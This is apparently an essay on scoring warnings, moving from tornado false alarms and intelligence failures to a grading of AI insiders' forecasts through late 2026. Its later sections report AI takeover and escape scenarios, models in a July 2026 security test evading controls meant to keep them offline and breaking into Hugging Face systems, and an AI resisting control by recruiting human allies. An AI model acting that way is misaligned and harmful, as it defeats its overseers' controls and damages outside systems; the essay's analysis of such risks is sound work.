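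Survivorship bias affects such stories too, so tornadoes provide a better test. The United States issues thousands of tornado warnings, and about three in four are false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. After allowing for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher.

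That is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter measured deaths and injuries, not whether people ignored warnings. Places with many false alarms may also differ from other places in ways the study's statistics missed. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto published surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether residents said they would take shelter, and residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they really were. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they would protect themselves.

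People may act differently when a siren sounds than they say they would in a survey, so the casualty figures deserve more weight than the surveys alone would suggest. But together the studies give little support to the idea that a few false alarms make people stop listening. Tornado warnings are also unusual because an official service issues them and taking shelter takes a few minutes. A company may be less patient with an engineer who has twice persuaded it to spend $2 million for nothing.

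Some loss of trust after a false alarm is reasonable. But the dam engineer's warning had a 17 per cent chance of being right, so the owners should have expected it to be a false alarm. Two separate warnings of that strength would both be wrong about 69 per cent of the time, so two false alarms are hardly a reason to think worse of her. They would count heavily against her if she had claimed to be 99 per cent sure each time. People who state realistic probabilities are therefore better protected against losing trust if the danger doesn't appear.

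### Are failures inevitable?

Betts doubts that any method can prevent failures of warning. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* he argues that evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent and reforms decay. He attributes major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. The usual remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate or always planning for the worst case, are either impractical or create new problems. For example, if the dam owners planned for the worst case and lowered the water after every warning, they would spend twice what they saved.

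Betts's later book is no more hopeful. In *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review for the CIA's journal, Dujmovic (2007) explains that Betts asks policymakers to accept occasional disaster. The reviewer for The American Interest, a friend and former colleague of Betts, calls him a fatalist but concedes that it is hard to show he is wrong.

Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, describes a paradox in Betts's work. Betts holds that accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure, which encourages people to look for a cure, but also that failures are inevitable, which implies that there isn't one. Dahl's research on failed plots suggests a way to resolve the paradox. If the signals before a disaster are often too general to act on, collecting more precise information would prevent some failures.

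Betts is probably right that some failures will always occur, but that does not determine how many. A doctor who can't diagnose every patient correctly can still get better at diagnosis. Betts's argument is strongest as a reason to prepare for warnings that fail, for example by keeping enough soldiers at the front to hold out until the reserves arrive.

### Punished for both kinds of mistake

An organisation can also respond to failure by replacing one kind of mistake with another. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe how critics blamed American agencies for missing the attacks of September 2001 and then for seeing weapons in Iraq that weren't there. An agency blamed for missing a danger starts to issue warnings on weaker evidence. When that produces false alarms, it demands stronger evidence again and misses the next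 danger. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong". Iraq fits this pattern because analysts had underestimated its weapons before the Gulf War and were determined not to do so again.

Their argument uses signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell danger from safety from how readily they raise the alarm. Imagine that an agency gives every case a score for how dangerous it looks. The scores of harmless cases follow a bell curve around 0 and those of real dangers follow one around 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so some mistakes are unavoidable. The agency can only choose the score at which it sounds the alarm, unless it finds better evidence that moves the curves apart. The last column applies each agency's alarm to the dam, with its base rate of 5 per cent:

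| Agency | Real dangers that set off an alarm | Harmless cases that set off an alarm | Chance that an alarm about the dam is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid of missing a danger (alarm at 0) | 84% | 50% | 8% |
| Afraid of false alarms (alarm at 1) | 50% | 16% | 14% |
| Better evidence (real dangers average 2, alarm at 1) | 84% | 16% | 22% |

An agency that moves from the second row to the first after a disaster will catch more dangers, but it is no better at telling real dangers from harmless ones, and its alarms no longer justify even lowering the water. Its managers can present the change as an improvement, though only the agency in the third row has improved.

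Tetlock and Mellers admit that nobody knows how much real agencies could improve, because agencies have avoided the measurements that would show it. Analysts protect themselves with words such as "could" and "possibly", which some readers take to mean 20 per cent and others 80. Tetlock and Mellers want them to give numbers and then check, over many forecasts, whether events they called 80 per cent likely happened 80 per cent of the time.

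Hundreds of forecasts can reveal whether someone is overconfident, although a single forecast of 80 per cent can't be proved wrong. This partly answers the objection that wars and revolutions are too unusual for numbers to mean much. There is also some evidence that making forecasters answerable for outcomes helps. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, followed more than a thousand forecasters through a ten-month tournament and found long-term benefits. But tournament forecasters get regular feedback, unlike an analyst watching for a rare surprise attack.

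Numerical estimates also help separate the analyst's job from the official's. An official who finds even a 1 per cent risk intolerable can act on a 1 per cent estimate and defend that choice in public, without pressing analysts for a higher figure. If the dam engineer believes the risk is 17 per cent but tells the owners 60 to make sure they act, they will empty the reservoir when they should only have lowered the water, and will have good reason to distrust her next estimate.

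## What AI insiders have warned of since 2019, and what came of it

AI companies are a hard test for these methods, because most of what their insiders have warned of has not had time to happen. For most of this period no regulator kept a register of AI employees' concerns like the NRC's, so a researcher has to assemble the pool from public statements. A simple rule is to include a warning if it meets four conditions:

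- The speaker worked, or had worked, at a company that trains large AI models, or was such a company.
- The speaker gave the warning in public between January 2019 and August 2026.
- It concerned a danger from AI, or the way a company was handling that danger.
- It was a considered statement, such as a resignation, testimony, a decision about a release or a written forecast.

The rule for including cases doesn't depend on their outcomes, but the table still favors well-known ones, because resignations that no newspaper noticed are very hard to find. The table lists 13 well-documented cases. Many others would qualify, including those of several more people who left OpenAI in 2024. *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

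| Date | Speaker and access | Claim | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI, which had built the language model GPT-2 | People could use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam | Wrong about GPT-2, borne out for later models |
| June 2022 | Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested its conversational AI, LaMDA | LaMDA was sentient | Too vague to score, since nobody agrees on a test |
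| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had just left Google | AI might overtake people much sooner than the 30 to 50 years he once expected | Still open |
| May 2023 | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with hundreds of others | AI posed a risk of human extinction | Still open, with no date |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, joint head of OpenAI's team for controlling future AI | Safety had come second to products, and his team was short of computing power | Largely borne out |
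| June 2024 | Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in the "Right to Warn" letter | Companies knew of risks they had little duty to disclose, and confidentiality agreements kept staff quiet | Borne out on the agreements |
| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring | AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" | Still open |
| September 2024 | William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher | AGI could come in as little as three years; hundreds of engineers could once have stolen OpenAI's best models | Still open; no public evidence settles the claim about theft |
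| January 2025 | Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher | No company had solved the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend | Borne out |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, in advice to the US government | "Powerful AI" would probably arrive in late 2026 or early 2027 | Still open, but not for long |
| April 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and four co-authors | AI could automate AI research in 2027 and then escape human control | Still open; some early steps borne out |
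| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic | The world was "in peril" from AI, biological weapons and other crises | Too vague to score |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig, a researcher leaving OpenAI | Advertising would tempt OpenAI to exploit what people confide in ChatGPT | Still open, with no date |

### Claims about the present

Only four of the 13 warnings can be judged right or wrong, even tentatively. Three of those were right, and all three described conditions that already existed at the time.

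OpenAI had promised Leike's team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. When he resigned in 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received the promised share. Leike was well placed to know whether his team lacked computing power, since he co-led it. His broader claim about OpenAI's priorities was a judgement that its other leaders could dispute.

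The "Right to Warn" letter also had good evidence for its complaint about confidentiality. A few weeks earlier, Vox had revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI soon dropped the terms. This evidence does little to support the letter's separate warning about possible human extinction.

Adler's claim was true but deserves little credit, because no leading company claimed to have solved the problem. Saunders's claim about theft was bolder, and an inspector with access to OpenAI's old security records could have checked it. His forecast of AGI will be harder to judge, since "as little as three years" could also mean much longer.

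OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is the only one of the four that mostly failed. The company published a small version in February 2019 and larger ones in stages. That November it released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Nothing much worse happened once anybody could download the full model, which weakens any argument that the delay averted the harm. People did later use stronger models for phishing and fake articles, so OpenAI was right about where the technology was heading. A nine-month delay was also a minor precaution that a fairly low probability of harm could justify.

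Lemoine's evidence that LaMDA was sentient was largely the statements it produced about its feelings. LaMDA was trained on a huge amount of human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings, so it could have produced such statements whether or not it had any. The statements were therefore about as likely in either case. Lemoine's job let him hold many more conversations with LaMDA than an outsider could, but more evidence of the same kind did not help settle the question. Google rejected his claim and dismissed him in July 2022.

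Sharma and Hitzig both resigned in February 2026, but Hitzig's warning is easier to check. Sharma named no mechanism or date. Hitzig, who resigned as OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, described a mechanism: a company that earns money from advertisers has a reason to use the private things people have told its chatbot. An auditor could check whether OpenAI uses such information to select advertisements.

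### Kokotajlo's picture of 2026

The forecasts that give dates deserve more attention, because they can clearly fail. The oldest is *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), an imagined account of the next five years of AI. Kokotajlo was not yet an insider when he wrote it. He was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and joined OpenAI the year after. He says in it that he wrote a history of 2022, treated it as if it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on.

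*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of his predictions:

| Year described | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Of the predictions, 19 (54 per cent) were right and 7 were wrong. The share that were fully right fell from 78 per cent for the first year to 44 per cent for the third, as expected when each year of the story builds on the last. One person graded the predictions, and easy ones counted as much as hard ones. The record is still remarkable for an essay written more than a year before ChatGPT.

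Kokotajlo revisited the essay in an interview with a journalist, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He had expected training runs costing more than $100 million, and enough revenue in 2023 to pay for them. He had also expected that by 2025 developers would focus less on making models bigger than on letting them work longer before answering, in teams of models that checked each other's output. That is a fair description of the AI agents that companies now sell. He predicted that by 2026 the age of the AI assistant would have arrived and hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. The actual number is higher.

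When he was wrong about the technology, he had often expected events to come later than they did. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that he expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI that could beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025. Both came in late 2022. However, he was too optimistic about chip factories and wrongly expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024.

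Kokotajlo's largest mistake was about the harm from AI propaganda and censorship. In his essay, they grow so powerful that by 2026 Western liberals and conservatives use separate sets of technology. He accepts that he was probably wrong, though he says the uncertainty is large because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. OpenAI had worried about much the same harm with GPT-2.

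The essay is weak evidence for believing insiders, because Kokotajlo says he reasoned from technology that was already available. It has also been singled out from the stories written for a workshop on imagined futures, and a fairer test would grade all of them. In the same interview, he says that Anthropic's head Dario Amodei and a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AGI by now, but that far more people made the opposite mistake and dismissed AGI as science fiction. Any measure of how well people in the field have forecast should include both groups, though few retrospective articles cover either.

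### "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method to describe a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The company's AI takes over more and more of its research until, in late 2027, the AI is better than people at everything. In one of two endings, it escapes human control. Of the five authors, only Kokotajlo had worked at a leading AI company.

The title makes the forecast look more definite than it was. The authors later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year, but that their medians, the dates by which they thought the predicted event had a 50% chance of happening, were somewhat later. A year can be more likely than any other even if the event will probably happen after it.

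The first gradings covered 2025. That autumn, an outside reader estimated in *Checking in on AI-2027* that reality was about a month behind the scenario, though others disputed this in the comments. The scenario's own team was harsher in early 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts progress on measurable predictions at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace, so ten months of real time covered six and a half months of the scenario. That figure is an average over categories of prediction. The average over the 15 individual predictions is 75 per cent, but seven of those were about computing power, which the team thought a poor guide to how capable AI was becoming.

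Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions for 2025 held up, including that agents would be impressive but unreliable. One exception was the gap between American companies. The scenario had OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but the team found that the actual lead was two months at most.

The next grading, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, came in August and put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. The part of the scenario set in mid-2026 had done worse than the part before it:

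| Prediction for mid-2026 | The team's finding in August |
|---|---|
| China's government begins to nationalise AI research and gives most new chips to one group | No sign of it |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | Roughly right: four months on one index, which may understate the gap |
| China has about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI | Still a reasonable estimate |
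| The leading American company can keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff | Not achieved |

The team said its biggest error was about public interest in AI, because the survey it had chosen as the measure showed no increase. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raises the possibility that the survey was a bad choice, since AI seemed to the team a much bigger subject than a year earlier. A commenter objected that people who work on AI mostly hear from others interested in it. That is a good reason to keep using a measure chosen in advance, even a poor one.

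### Ahead of schedule or behind?

In November the team reversed its view of the pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was already speeding up its own development as much as it does five months later in the scenario. Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

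If the causes of a speed-up multiply together, AI's part in a doubling is

2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.7,

which is the figure that Lifland and colleagues use. To compare it with the scenario requires a conversion, because *AI 2027* gives AI's effect on algorithms alone and treats them as about half of all progress. By the end of 2026, OpenBrain's AI doubles the pace of work on algorithms. Overall progress is then roughly

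(0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 1) = 1.5 times as fast.

On METR's main estimate, reality is therefore ahead of the scenario. But Lorica reports that the doubling shrinks to a factor of 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. If AI caused 80 per cent of that too, it contributed a factor of about 1.3, and reality is behind the scenario. The estimate for Anthropic alone ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the tests are analysed. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. The scenario is probably close to the truth on this point, but the evidence can't show whether it is a few months fast or slow.

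Outsiders can't easily check METR's work either. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say what kind of evidence was missing. That is better than silence, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement.

Several commentators published alarming articles within a week of the report, and they should not count as separate confirmation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra works at METR with the people who wrote the report, though she did not work on it, and both Lifland and Kokotajlo commented on her article. Anthropic's statement to investors that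 it "may imminently meet" the threshold is more independent, but the company was selling shares at the time and had some reason to make its technology sound powerful.

The team's forecasts have also moved a great deal. One milestone is when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median for it was late 2029 at the start of the year, mid-2028 by April (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*) and November 2027 in August. Lifland had the same data, but his August median was January 2030, more than two years after Kokotajlo's. By November all the authors expected AI to surpass human researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Three months earlier, the acceleration that METR's report implied had less than a 4 per cent chance under even their most aggressive model.

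These authors announced each revision, with reasons, before the old date had passed, which makes it less likely that they were revising to avoid ever being wrong. FutureSearch, a forecasting group whose members had thought the scenario too fast, noted that the authors moved towards its more cautious view during 2025 and then back. The scenario's critics and its authors were therefore both wrong about something within 18 months, which suggests that nobody should be very confident about the next 18 months.

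### Aschenbrenner's forecasts

Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* argued that steady growth in computing power and better algorithms would lead to AGI by 2027. Two people have graded it on an effective altruism forum. One scorecard, from mid-2026 and also called *Situational Awareness*, covers most of his main claims. The other, *How did Leo do?*, from March 2026, adds details on revenue.

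| Forecast | Kind | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, computing power and investment keep growing fast | Capability and spending | On track |
| AI revenue reaches $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | Business | Behind in March, when the most generous estimate was $60 billion |
| Models that anyone can download fall far behind | Capability | Wrong; the best were three to six months behind |
| AI can do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Capability | Still open |
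| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Politics | Still open |
| Key AGI secrets leak to China within one to two years | Harm | Undetermined |
| AI rapidly improves itself between 2027 and 2029 | Capability | Too early to grade |

The revenue forecast was probably wrong, but the published figures stop a few months before its deadline. An error of less than a factor of two is also small in a market that was growing several-fold a year.

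Whether the leak happened is undetermined, because successful spying stays secret. Aschenbrenner's deadline passed in June 2026, and historians may need Chinese archives to learn whether he was right, as historians of 1941 needed Russian ones. His forecast about downloadable models bears on the same danger. If Chinese companies can stay within six months of the leaders, either they are good at their own research or they are learning from American work, openly or secretly, and it is impossible to tell which from their results alone.

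On AGI, the mid-2026 scorecard found strong programming agents but no AI that had carried out a whole research project by itself. METR's report has since made a 2027 arrival more plausible. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions another sign, preliminary tests in which one of Anthropic's models matched human experts at choosing promising research ideas, but only on problems whose answers the testers could verify.

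Anthropic's forecast has the earliest deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction but criticizes the prediction as imprecise. The post proposes a testable interpretation and concludes that the prediction will probably fail. Anthropic could have avoided some of the coming argument over the result by writing its own resolution criteria in 2025.

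### Predicting capability and predicting harm

These forecasters have predicted what AI can do more accurately than what people would do with it. One reason is that capability tends to follow trends in computing power and research, which forecasters can extrapolate, while harm also depends on whether anyone wants to cause it and how well others defend against it. Kokotajlo thinks he may have gone wrong on propaganda partly because he assumed that technology companies would keep steering political debate, and many stopped.

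Another reason is that harm is harder to measure than capability. Anyone can run a test on a model, but a successful propaganda campaign may go unnoticed. One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that the scenario's claims about whether AI shares its makers' goals are nearly impossible to grade until something goes badly wrong. It is therefore less certain that a harm "did not happen" than that a capability arrived.

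Most of the predicted harms also lie ahead. In "AI 2027", Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model in February 2027, and the struggle for control comes later. The forecast's successes so far are on the easier part. "AI 2027" warned from the start that its forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, because AI's effect on its own development would then make past trends unreliable.

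A good record of forecasting AI capability should still change how people see the warnings. Someone who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of AGI by 2030, and a 10 per cent chance that AGI would lead to a catastrophe, should put the chance of such a catastrophe at 3 per cent (0.3 × 0.1). If Kokotajlo's record persuades this person that AGI by 2030 is 60 per cent likely, the chance of catastrophe doubles to 6 per cent. Raising the 10 per cent figure takes a different kind of evidence, such as tests of whether AI systems obey their developers when they could get away with disobeying. Asked how far his first essay should make people believe his second, Kokotajlo told Collier, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

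### Who is missing

The pool contains people who chose to speak and were able to. Each group of missing people distorts it differently:

| Missing group | How worried insiders seem | How accurate their warnings seem |
|---|---|---|
| People whose contracts forbid criticism | Too little | Unclear |
| People who raised a concern inside and got it fixed | Too little | Too low |
| People who raised a concern inside and learned that it was mistaken | Little effect | Too high |
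| People who stayed because they disagreed with the critics | Too much | Little effect |
| People whose alarming forecasts failed and were forgotten | Little effect | Too high |

Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's agreement when he left in 2024, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former staff keep their shares. Few people would take such a risk, so the former staff who spoke out before May 2024 were probably only the most determined critics. Their determination is good evidence that they were sincere, but not that they were right. Those who had signed may have known the most damaging facts, or may have had little to report.

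Concerns raised inside a company leave even less trace, whether managers fix the problem or show that there wasn't one. Nobody outside knows how often each happens, so it's unclear whether the missing cases make insiders' warnings look more or less accurate than they were.

The easiest gap to overlook is the missing views of insiders who disagree with the warnings. Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 employees think it is reckless and 900 do not. If ten of the 100 resign and explain why, while the 900 keep working, the public hears ten insiders on one side and none on the other. Those who stay also have reasons to keep quiet or to persuade themselves, since most of them own shares, so their silence does not show that they have confidence in the company. Some share the critics' fears and think they can do more good from inside. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, so he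 objected to one company's conduct and not to building advanced AI at all.

An anonymous survey of all of a company's current and former staff would reduce most of these distortions. Respondents would need to give probabilities and dates, not just say whether they are "concerned".

### How much 13 warnings can show

With three warnings right out of four, a standard 95 per cent interval for the true share runs from 19 to 99 per cent. The evidence is weaker than even that interval suggests, because the calculation assumes a random sample of independent cases. Eight of the 13 warnings came wholly or mainly from people who were or had been at OpenAI, and Kokotajlo and Saunders both signed the "Right to Warn" letter and gave their own warnings. The pool may be better evidence about one company in 2024 than about AI insiders in general.

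These cases do give some support to insiders' claims about their own work. When insiders described things such as their team's computing power or the contract in front of them, outsiders who looked into it mostly found that they were right, which is a reason to investigate such claims quickly. The cases give much less support to insiders' forecasts, since the most successful forecast among them was made by an outsider using public information.

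Lists of past warnings have an unusual survivorship bias when the warning is of human extinction. If one came true, nobody would be left to record it, so every such warning on a list must be either unresolved or wrong. The lack of a fulfilled warning is therefore no evidence against them, but a missed deadline is, which is why the dated warnings matter. Anthropic's forecast is due in early 2027, Saunders's three-year period ends in September 2027, and Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI runs to the end of that year. In September 2026, before any of those dates, another group of insiders began to resign with warnings of their own.

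## Grading the AI insider warnings of late 2026

The first insider to give a warning was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit by early October. In November Paul Christiano, a new member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, warned that AI might take control from humans within three years. Christiano had not resigned, but his board seat makes him an insider too. Nobody knows yet how these warnings will turn out, so hindsight can't affect their grades.

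### What they said, and how the companies replied

Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes Coxon's charge that neither company "is acting responsibly". In his best-known sentence, Coxon said that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

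Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct. Alignment is the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considered the risk from current models low, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026).

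Robinson explained his departure in The Atlantic on 3 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures".

Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto in the second week of November. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He gave more figures in a podcast the following week.

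| Speaker | Claims of fact | Predictions | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Both companies are acting irresponsibly; people building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030 | Models will soon be able to hack anything | A temporary ban on improving models may be necessary |
| Hubinger | Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | More than a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade | None in his reply |
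| Robinson | OpenAI's culture is broken, and its failures are growing in scale | Failures will keep happening | AI companies need the rigour of nuclear plants |
| Christiano | Both companies' security is too weak to stop theft | A high risk of takeover within three years | Stop improving training algorithms until security is better |

The companies' official replies were less specific than the warnings. paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Anthropic told CBS it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and that OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets. OpenAI replied to Robinson that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. An outsider can't check either statement without knowing which safeguards or practices the company means.

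Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, went further, telling CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Coxon agreed with him about the danger but thought a temporary ban might be necessary, while Amodei's plan, as paddo points out, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

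### Coxon and Hubinger

Coxon's job let him see clearly how fast models were improving and what his colleagues said about it, but he saw the safety work less clearly. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would make it do so later. His charge of irresponsibility against Anthropic is therefore a judgement about taking part in the race, not a report of misconduct he had witnessed.

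The sentence about the end of the decade is a claim about what people believe, and it contains the word "could". Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, objects to repeating such a warning as a date. Later writers made a similar change when they turned Sorge's forecasts into 22 June. Hubinger's agreement does not confirm the date, because his decade runs to 2036, six years after Coxon's deadline.

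Neither man described the path to extinction in much detail. According to Zeteo, Coxon told CNN that today's models scared him less than the idea of AI making itself more intelligent. This begins to describe a mechanism but doesn't explain how such an AI would get past people's defences or why it would try. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that the warnings define neither the hazard nor the harm. Benthall's title mocks a phrase from Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon. The complaint is fair, since nobody can score a forecast of "similarly bad outcomes" without a list of them.

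Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, makes a weaker criticism, that Coxon did not say what people should do. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban, though he did not say who would enforce it or what would end it.

Hubinger's most useful statement is that Anthropic lacks a plan for aligning superintelligence, because his job covers that question directly and the admission embarrasses his employer. His figure of 10 per cent is harder to attribute to inside knowledge. Nolan notes that machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2022 typically put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe from AI at 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when the question was about losing control of it. Those respondents had not seen the models of 2026. Hubinger's forecast is a stronger claim because the survey set no ten-year deadline, but people could reach a figure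 near his without his access.

Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, though he kept his OpenAI shares. Leaving then, like Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's agreement, is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said.

### Robinson

Robinson had the best access for the claims he made. He worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, and The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) credits him with the safety reports for 12 launches. Someone in that job sees which tests finish on time and what managers do when a test goes badly.

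"Culture is broken", the phrase in the headlines, is too vague to score. Robinson's complaint that OpenAI's sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care is easier to score, because launches are documented. An auditor with the 12 files could count the days between each model's final version and its release, list the tests that staff shortened or dropped, and count the known problems that remained. If testing time had grown as the models became more capable, Robinson would look mistaken.

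His prediction of periodic failures, like "the seals will give trouble" before a shuttle flight, deserves little credit, because any company that releases complicated software will have some. He took more of a risk in writing that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable". He cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models undergoing a security test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One serious incident can't establish a trend, but OpenAI's logs of smaller incidents might.

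His advice to copy nuclear plants is sensible but incomplete. Rules alone did not make operators at the Saint Lucie plant willing to raise concerns, and the regulator learned this by sending inspectors to interview them. An AI company would need inspectors as well as the procedures, though the procedures are easier to copy.

### Christiano

Christiano's warning is the most precise of the three. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and in which an ordinary person or even the American president could not stop them. He also gave several probabilities, which depend on what developers do:

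| Event | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover within three years | "Something like a coin flip" | Development continues as fast as possible |
| Takeover within one year | Nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent | None stated |
| Takeover within one year | Significantly more than 10 per cent | Developers take no precautions that would slow them much |
| Superintelligence within one year | About one in three | Development does not slow |

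The first figure comes from Wells and the others from the transcript in Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. They fit together reasonably well. If the risk were the same every year, a 50 per cent chance over three years would mean an annual risk of

1 − 0.5^(1/3), or about 21 per cent,

which is significantly more than 10. A headline that gives only the coin flip leaves out the condition, and one that gives only the 10 per cent leaves out two of the three years.

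His qualifications are unusually broad. He led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent a standard method of training models from human feedback, and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He now runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. But he had only recently joined the board, and he said he was speaking as a private citizen. Some of the evidence he cited was already public, such as METR's research on Anthropic and a month in which AI systems produced hundreds of mathematical results. That evidence supports his forecast of capability better than his forecast of takeover, because an AI can be very good at mathematics and still obey instructions.

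His claim about security is the easiest to test. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. If that is right, someone might steal the methods of a company that slowed down for safety and then overtake it. He therefore wanted developers to stop improving their algorithms until they had fixed their security, which he thought would take at least months, possibly six to 12 months. He admitted that few people shared this view.

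*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports the expert's view that an AI resisting control could recruit human allies and confuse the public about who was to blame. That would make the main forecast harder to score, because people might disagree about whether a takeover was under way. Judges would need to rely on earlier events that are easier to recognise.

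### Who could check what

The next table gives a proposed test for one or two claims from each speaker. The deadlines and cut-offs are suggestions, and the speakers should have the chance to correct them before anyone uses them.

| Claim | Who could check it now | Proposed resolution criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon: people building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030 | A polling firm, with an anonymous survey of technical staff at both companies | Right if at least half give extinction by the end of 2030 a chance of 5 per cent or more |
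| Hubinger: Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence | Outside researchers with access to Anthropic's internal plans | Wrong if most of them judge that a written plan existed in September 2026 and was on track |
| Robinson: failures are growing in scale | An auditor with OpenAI's incident logs | Right if average severity, on a scale fixed beforehand, rises in both 2027 and 2028 |
| Christiano: poorly skilled intruders could take most algorithmic secrets | Security testers whom the companies do not choose | Wrong if ordinary testers fail to reach them in four weeks |
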